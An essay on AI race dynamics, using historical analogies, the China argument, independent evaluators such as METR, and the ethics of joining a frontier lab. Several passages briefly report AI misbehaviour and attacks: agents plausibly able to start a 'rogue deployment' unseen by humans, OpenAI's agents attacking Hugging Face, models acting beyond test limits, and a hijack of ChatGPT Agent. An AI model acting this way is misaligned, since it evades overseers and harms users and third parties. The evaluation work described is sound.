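*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two groups of clever, well-meaning people who raced against an opponent who wasn't racing. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he saw what it could lead to. But German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Einstein mainly requested a link between the government and the physicists, and help with money and uranium, which was much less than a crash programme. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, after a British report had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

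In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme of their own. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. The Americans didn't know this and carried on. Belfield thinks they plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This is speculative, and the British report suggests the bomb didn't depend on Szilárd's advocacy alone.

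Szilárd's fear was reasonable at the time, as Belfield accepts, because nobody in 1941 could have known what Germany would decide the next year. Continuing the work is harder to defend after late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then asked to leave Los Alamos because his reason for being there had gone, and he was the only scientist who resigned over it.

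Daniel Ellsberg's story is about the "missile gap". He spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research institute that advised the American air force. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile the previous August, and secret estimates suggested that with a crash effort it could have several hundred by 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks. He and another young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

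In 1961 American intelligence found that the missile gap did not exist. Ellsberg's memoir gives the Soviet total as four, the figure in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example. The declassified estimate from September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers, but both figures are far below the hundreds he had been told to expect. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States didn't slow its own build-up when it found out. Ellsberg later blamed his access to secrets for his belief in the gap, because he and his colleagues had trusted the classified estimates and stopped asking whether the threat was real.

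Readers of Belfield's post objected that he had picked cases that suited his argument, and that hindsight makes the choices look easier than they were. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The United States expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and wasn't claiming that most races are mistaken.

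Another of his examples complicates the case for one side stepping back first. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. One side's restraint may achieve nothing if its rival can't see it or doesn't believe it.

These stories have little bearing on Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see each other's products and know that the other is racing. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats only the race between companies, mostly American ones, as real and calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction. If either race rests on a mistaken belief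 about a rival, as the missile gap did, it is the one with China.

### The argument from China

Amodei argued for a democratic lead in AI in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share in the economic benefits or face a much stronger military. Amodei has also warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

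This argument can make racing the better choice in a situation where it was foolish before. Suppose that a rival's safe win is worth only 0.2, because the rival is an authoritarian state that might use AI to rule indefinitely. Holding back together is then worth 0.6 to each side, if it merely postpones an even contest. At the highest risks in the table, 30 per cent with one racer and 60 per cent with two, holding back was always better. Now, if the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.70 and holding back 0.60. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.24 and holding back 0.14. Both sides therefore race, and each ends up with 0.24.

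So a person can call AI a race without believing that the risk is low, if they believe that losing would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. This view is coherent, but it should be stated openly, because in this example it leads both sides to accept a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could reason this way, as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

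Max Tegmark called Amodei's strategy the "entente delusion" in an October 2024 essay. He argued that developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the democracies would be racing towards something that nobody would control. It hardly matters who builds AGI first unless developers can control it, in which case Amodei's question about who does so becomes very important. Most of their disagreement about China depends on their views of this risk, which neither can prove.

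Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to answer both worries in 2024. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it by spending the extra time on alignment. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a company doing roughly this. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to hold off from attacking while America pulled ahead. America would then have to pressure China into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to care about alignment, and they see little sign that it does under Trump. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

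Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

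This is decent evidence against a secret Chinese sprint, though outsiders can't observe debates inside the Chinese leadership and have to infer a lot from official documents. Several Chinese companies also say they want to build AGI. The evidence doesn't show what China would do if America held back, which is the most important question for a slowdown. Even without sprinting, China could build AGI first if everyone ahead of it stopped.

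Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 included eventual coordination with China, but the responses were not encouraging. Trump rejected the plan, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America was ahead and would stay there. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei also supports chip controls and says democracies must lead, so a Chinese official who believed him could reasonably conclude that the slowdown was meant to preserve America's advantage.

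The two governments have since agreed on the hotline for AI incidents, which is easier to accept than a slowdown because it doesn't weaken either country's position. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China stops the United States from restraining AI, China is in a great position to propose that both slow down. Trump's answer suggests that the obstacle is partly fear of losing and partly his desire to win.

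## The case for smaller research groups and independent evaluators

People who worry about AI can join a frontier developer or campaign against one, but they can also work for organisations that study and test AI without building the largest models. Supporters of this option argue that much of the work that reduces risk, such as finding flaws in a model or in a company's reasoning about it, doesn't require building a bigger model. They also argue that people with no model to sell can publish findings that a company would be reluctant to publish about itself.

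In 2022, Beth Barnes left OpenAI after three years and founded the evaluator METR because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for AI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she also says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and felt she would be more effective outside it.

### What outsiders have found

Besides testing models, METR checks what developers claim about them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's staff read the argument along with non-public material from the company. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), they judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which isn't the same as judging the risk to be high. They expected Anthropic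 to revise the public report and updated their review to account for the planned changes, but their verdict stayed the same.

An evaluator can also compare companies that would not show each other their unreleased models. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without any human knowing. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was a different scenario, but it made the warning look less far-fetched.

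Government institutes have produced the clearest example of outsiders making a product safer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker, but CAISI's team combined them with a way of hijacking the AI itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK's AI Security Institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI retrained models in response. However, fixing a security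 flaw costs a company much less than holding back a model.

Non-profit researchers can also ask questions that a company has little commercial reason to ask. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) covers a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed the tools were making them faster. AI tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what people felt and what METR measured still matters. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence and estimated only a doubling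 of pace for the company as a whole.

Small companies that don't sell products are harder to assess. Safe Superintelligence has said little in public about its research, so its clearest effect so far has been to show that investors will back a safety-focused company without a product. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, was more open at first. Late that year its researchers described early experiments with sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the many concepts that a neural network stores on top of one another. Conjecture contributed to the idea as a small company, but Anthropic and others took it much further in 2023, and applying it to a frontier model required a developer that had its own. Conjecture later moved into products.

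### The access problem

The main objection to relying on small groups is that they need models, records, staff time and computing power that the large developers control. METR's predecessor faced this problem when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the evaluators as saying that, to judge the model's risks reliably, they would need to test the final version and do their own further training on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in saying so, but the same few organisations do keep coming up.

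Developers also worry about what outsiders might leak or break. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that attackers later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testers' set-ups had let its models act beyond a test's intended limits. These incidents are fair reasons for care, but hardly for keeping the work in-house, since the developers' own tests went wrong in the same way in 2026.

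Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, partly solve the problem because researchers don't need permission to study them. With GLM-5.3, for example, outsiders could study a model nearly as skilled at cyber exploits as Mythos about eight months after Anthropic first had that capability. Today's open-weight models are also far stronger than the 2023 ones that Amodei compared to bacteria, so his argument that safety researchers need capable models no longer implies that they must work for a frontier developer. But someone studying GLM-5.3 won't learn how Anthropic trained Claude or what Claude has done inside the company.

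To examine a developer's models, outsiders need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers asked companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google for a "safe harbour", the Ukrainian news site Mezha reported. They feared that a company might ban or sue them for testing its products without permission. Amodei went further in June 2026, proposing that frontier developers be required to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments ensure evaluators have funding and access. This would stop a developer from turning every evaluator away, but it could still choose the one it preferred. Even government institutes rely largely on voluntary agreements, which is why Anthropic could refuse a British agency access to its latest model.

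### Embedded evaluators so far

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and processes. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, as one step in a wider plan for pacing AI, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

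The companies then reached rather different arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. The most detailed accounts of OpenAI's terms are Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

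| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Material selected for each assessment; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information | Assessors can talk freely only to approved employees |
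| Publishing | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models, and METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created a lower tier of access for narrow investigations, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio is starting in this tier.

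OpenAI's assessors will study some important questions. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers and whether anyone could detect an attempt. But Zvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR asked to analyse internal incidents and instead got a study of one large training run. Goodfire, the fourth group, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Zvi thinks looks much like contract work. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may prove true, but OpenAI hasn't yet given anyone the access that Altman promised.

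OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators who can interview employees learn much less if those employees fear for their jobs.

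Even a cooperative company can leave the public with little to check. METR's November report on Anthropic's pace came from a separate project that began before the embedded team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. That reliance on trust matters because METR's estimate of a doubling is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a good one, but it applies to the evidence that outsiders would need to judge how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement.

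### Auditors chosen by the company they audit

Karpf compares Amodei's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they are there only because the law requires it. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators with similar salaries would be paid by funders with a stake in Anthropic, and that those earning a fifth as much would apply for jobs there.

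The comparison with Andersen is only partly fair to METR. Enron paid Andersen large fees, whereas METR says it accepts no payment for assessing risks. But companies do give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and it needs both for much of its work. Anthropic could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing them, even if it has never paid METR.

SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, criticizes METR as a check on Anthropic, saying it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He is right about the last point. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it did so voluntarily, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

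Independent evaluators have too few staff to examine everything at a frontier lab. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to find real problems wherever they have time to look and to miss others. But a few people can still achieve a lot. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

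The evidence for METR's independence is stronger than Gyges allows. METR staff published an unfavourable verdict on Anthropic's risk report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave them more access than it gave any other evaluator. This makes it unlikely that METR is captured or that Anthropic punishes criticism, though METR has not yet published anything that would seriously damage Anthropic's business.

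METR partly anticipated Gyges in an older post on its auditing role. It described its early work with developers as informal pilots and called for evaluators with formal arrangements and guaranteed access, which it said it didn't yet have. In October METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews and to be open about redactions. METR seems to agree with its critics that an evaluator shouldn't have to depend on a developer's goodwill.

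*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the harsher claim that evaluations, a flagship project of the AI safety community, have ended up helping the companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 lends this some support. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to work with an outside evaluator, while the government signalled it would not regulate them for now. If evaluators make regulation seem unnecessary, they could leave the public less safe even when all their findings are correct.

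The findings may also be wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that tests become less accurate as systems become more complex, and called the testing of groups of AI agents "a mess". An independent evaluator with full access would still have this problem.

### When small groups grow

Small groups can come under commercial pressure too, as OpenAI did after starting as a non-profit. METR had 20 employees in 2024, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

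However, OpenAI needed outside capital because it was building frontier models. An evaluator doesn't need a frontier model of its own, and $71 million is tiny compared with Anthropic's commitments. An evaluator can grow a great deal without selling anything, as long as donors keep funding it.

The greater danger for an evaluator is coming to depend on one company for access. If METR lost Anthropic's cooperation now, it would still have work to do at OpenAI, which makes it easier to publish bad news about either. In October, according to Reuters' sources, the talks included a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule was meant to prevent leaks of trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator much more dependent on the company it was evaluating.

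## Whether it is right to take part because someone worse would

Someone who worries about AI might join a frontier developer on the grounds that the job would otherwise go to a person who worries less. Companies say much the same about their own place in the race. This is the replaceability argument, and it has four premises:

1. The work will go ahead whether or not I take part.
2. Whoever took my place would do it worse.
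3. My taking part doesn't enlarge the work or speed it up.
4. Only the outcome matters morally.

If all four are true, I should take part, because refusing would only make things worse. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from a killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

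### Whether the work would go ahead anyway

This premise is most plausible when many able people compete for a fixed number of jobs. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would save nine, Sophie saves only one additional life a week by taking the job. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she probably causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would have, and she may cause fewer because she cares about the climate. He uses this argument to defend taking such jobs in order to give away much of the salary.

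The most skilled AI researchers are harder to replace than Sophie. Amodei's argument about recruitment assumes that rivals want these people badly enough to change their practices to attract them. If so, a company can't easily replace a researcher who refuses to work there, and the refusal may slow the company's work a little.

Someone who loses a job to another candidate usually goes to work somewhere else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, argues that comparing oneself only with one's replacement ignores the chain of moves that follows. Suppose that a reluctant chemist would do 2 units of weapons research a year and his keen rival would do 10. By taking the job, the chemist seems to prevent 8 units. But the rival then goes to a second laboratory and replaces someone who would have done 6 units and who now leaves the field. The total across both laboratories falls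 from 16 to 12, so the chemist has prevented only 4. If the second laboratory is growing and hires the rival without replacing anyone, the total rises to 18, so the chemist has added 2 units by taking the job. These numbers are invented, but AI companies that are short of researchers look more like the growing laboratory.

The premise is also harder to defend for a company than for an employee. The number of frontier developers wasn't fixed in 2021, so Anthropic didn't keep a worse company out by becoming one. It has to argue that its rivals would have built much the same models at much the same time without it, which is a claim about the history of the race.

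### Whether the replacement would be worse

MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than anyone else in his place would have. Glover's scientist similarly considers working as slowly as he can without getting fired.

A safety-focused developer can't defend itself this way, because it has to be very good at building AI to stay at the frontier. Its staff are better than their replacements only if the extra care they bring outweighs any extra capability they add. They are also poorly placed to judge this because, as Zarkesh argues, they have a motive to think badly of their rivals.

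### Whether joining changes anything else

Glover thinks that people who say "someone else will do it" usually leave out the side effects of their choice, so he doesn't conclude that the scientist should take the weapons job. The scientist could instead look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. If he accepts the job, he makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts but secretly works slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover adds that side effects sometimes spiral, as each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same. A few refusals can therefore matter more than their direct effect suggests.

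These effects don't always decide the matter. Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. A well-known AI researcher is in a different position, because others may notice if she refuses and may treat her joining as an endorsement.

Some people argue instead that their part is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch. On the next, each takes a single bean from every bowl and tells himself that nobody could notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. So a researcher who makes frontier models slightly more dangerous can't count her contribution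 as zero. But this doesn't answer someone who says that her replacement would have done the same harm, because the total would then be the same without her.

If joining speeds up the work, the moral standard is also higher. MacAskill thinks a harmful job is easiest to justify when the people at risk would want you to take it. Extinction threatens everyone, so if a careful researcher lowers the risk, everyone has a reason to want her there. But if she brings the danger closer, she is helping to create a threat. MacAskill compares this to bombing a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that civilians will die. He thinks the benefit would have to be much greater than the harm, and that killing 100 civilians to save 101 wouldn't be enough. So a slight reduction in the total risk may not justify the risk a developer creates.

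### George the chemist and integrity

The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the premise that only the outcome matters. In his 1973 example, which MacAskill retells, a chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons. If George refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the work with far greater zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they produce, will tell him to accept, but Williams thinks he has a strong moral reason to refuse.

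Williams objects to treating George's opposition to the work as one more unpleasant feeling to enter in the sum, because it is part of how George understands right and wrong. The objection doesn't rest on how miserable George would be in the job, since a utilitarian can count that misery and find it small beside the damage his rival would do. If George sees his own convictions as things that merely happen to him, he loses his integrity in the literal sense of being a whole person. What he must do with his working life then depends on how keen a stranger is to do the job.

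Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other famous example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious.

Glover replies that when someone refuses to take part in order to avoid doing harm himself, other people may suffer as a result. Strong moral feelings can also mislead, as when an atheist who went to church as a child feels guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. The objection also assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen, which Glover doubts. He says we can admire someone for being unable to shoot the captive and still think he decided wrongly.

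MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that many people aren't in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others oppose it only because they misunderstand what would serve their deeper aims. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but he did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing would have.

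The comparison with Engels helps a safety researcher whose deepest commitment is to lowering the risk from AI. If joining Anthropic lowers it, integrity gives her no reason to refuse. But the comparison doesn't help someone who believes that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, because that objection applies however reckless a rival is. Coxon raised a similar objection when he resigned.

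Although a company has no conscience to violate, it can lose something like integrity if it gives up its stated purpose and its promises one at a time, each time because a rival would behave worse. The replaceability argument could justify every step.

### Complicity and dirty hands

A getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery even if the gang could easily have found another driver. This is complicity, or shared responsibility for what a group does even if one's own part changes nothing. It gives people a reason not to join even if someone else would take their place. That reason is easy to underrate. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre replying to MacAskill observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for harm, because others share the responsibility.

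Almost everyone admires what Oskar Schindler did, so complicity can't always make taking part wrong. But he worked against the aims of the people he supplied. A safety researcher at Anthropic usually supports the company's aim of building powerful AI carefully, and her work makes the models easier to sell. She therefore shares some responsibility for what the company does with them, including things she argued against. Anthropic's leaders can't call themselves minor participants, because they decide what the company builds. The company is responsible for its own models and for any pressure it puts on others to hurry, but not for everything its rivals do.

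Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) joined a debate over whether a person can face a choice between two courses of action that are both wrong. Some philosophers thought so, while others said that the right principles would always leave one innocent choice. Walzer's name for the problem, "dirty hands", has come to mean an act that is justified but still involves doing wrong. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) quotes his remark that "it is by his dirty hands that we know" the moral politician. On Walzer's account, someone who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

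On this view, a person can be right to join a frontier developer and still owe something to the people she helps put at risk. She should admit that she is helping to put them at risk, and shouldn't think her good reasons cancel the wrong. A company would owe the public an honest account of the danger and support for rules that would make its gamble unnecessary. By this standard, Hubinger's blunt statement about extinction counts in Anthropic's favour, while the leaked draft bill counts against it because it set such a high bar for blocking a model.

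Most accounts of dirty hands describe a rare, momentary dilemma. *Learning how not to be good*, a paper on Machiavelli, criticises them for being too "static". The criticism is relevant to AI companies because they face much the same choice with every new model. Even if Anthropic was right to start in 2021, it needs a fresh justification for training its next model.

### When the reason for taking part lapses

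In a 1985 essay quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), Joseph Rotblat says he joined the American bomb project, from which he later resigned, because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never intended anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against the Germans.

In *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, Rotblat says he could see early on that his reason for joining the Manhattan Project no longer really justified his being there. He stayed, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb, and left only once he knew they had given up.

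Rotblat's reason depended on one fact about one rival, so news from Germany could end it. "Someone worse would do it" is not about any particular rival, and there will nearly always be someone worse. But the reason should still lapse if one of its premises stops being true. If an agreement stopped all the leading developers, the work would no longer go ahead without Anthropic. If Anthropic found that it was setting the pace for everyone else, it could no longer say that it was adding nothing. And if its rivals became as careful as Anthropic, they would no longer be worse replacements. The race to the top is meant to achieve this, so if the strategy fully succeeds, Anthropic loses this reason for being at the frontier.

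Rotblat's resignation didn't stop the bomb. It also did little at first to influence other scientists, because the American authorities told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him. He first told the full story four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He spent much of the time in between campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The good that Glover expects from a principled refusal depends on other people hearing about the refusal, which is a strong reason to object to agreements that keep former AI employees quiet.

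### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks from AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that Anthropic itself could be the company that causes this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

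Carlsmith believes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He also considers whether each developer should follow the policy it would want all developers to follow, in which case nobody would race. He answers that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so restraint by Anthropic wouldn't lead them to hold back too. Glover discusses a similar point about the question "what if everyone did that?" If the question must take into account that others will carry on regardless, it usually has the same answer as "what if I alone do it?"

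He defends taking the job without claiming that someone worse would get it. He thinks his background suits him unusually well to work on the constitution, and that Anthropic as a whole probably does more good than harm. A frontier developer can do things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and he judges that their value outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race and its risks. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

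Carlsmith questions both parts of this case. He acknowledges that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their constitution, in which case improving the document would achieve little. He is also less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he is wary of counting on the company to do good when that would hurt it badly. He doesn't think his decision depends on Anthropic's overall effect, since he knows people who do good work inside institutions he considers more harmful. Still, he accepts that an employee will tend to strengthen whatever the institution is doing, good or bad.

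He also worries that the job will change what he says and believes. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wanted. Money is a harder problem. When a reader objected that owning Anthropic shares would give him a stake in unsafe decisions, Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real. He still planned to accept the shares, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and family, and he planned to reconsider later. This is candid, but by the time he reconsiders, the shares may have influenced the judgement he would need to give them up. MacAskill suggests that people who fear being corrupted should bind themselves in advance, for example with a legal deed to give their earnings away.

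Carlsmith says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what the model wanted, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. In that case, the decision to stop would depend on what others would do, as the decision to join the race did. Rotblat, by contrast, left the Manhattan Project with no reason to think others would follow.

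## Whether safety-focused developers have sped up the race

A developer that says its rivals would have built much the same models anyway is making a claim about when those models would have appeared. Its critics have to show that some AI capability arrived earlier than it would have without the company. They often show only that the company was first at something, and its defenders answer that a rival caught up within months. Neither point establishes when the capability would have arrived otherwise.

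Suppose a company reaches some capability in January and a rival reaches it in May. If the rival would have got there in May anyway, the company brought the capability forward by four months. But if the rival hurried because it had seen the January model, and would otherwise have taken two years from then, the company brought the capability forward by two years. The gap is four months in both cases, so it is only a minimum estimate of the speed-up, unless the company also slowed the rival down, for example by hiring its best people.

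That exception matters for Anthropic, because its founders came from OpenAI and might have sped up OpenAI if they had stayed. Anthropic looks much worse in the comparison Elmore prefers, which is with a world where those same people worked to stop frontier AI.

The most useful evidence is about what rivals were planning before they saw a competitor's model and whether they moved staff or money afterwards. Outsiders know a little about this, mostly from journalists' interviews.

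### GPT-3

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says that in 2019 members of its founding team worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. The same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In a long history of the company, a critic from the safety movement guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

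Much of the critic's evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, when many researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot for one project. Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then delay its release.

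Hao also reports that after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing for one giant model. Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them, and Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their own researchers. This is good evidence against the claim that someone else was about to do what OpenAI did, since two companies that could have afforded to build such models had not decided to.

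But these facts also suggest that GPT-3 didn't start the race alone. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but most executives elsewhere did so only after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after Anthropic's founders had left. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has argued that slower scaling would have left a stock of unused computing power that someone could later have used all at once, with more disruptive results. The critic replies that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them.

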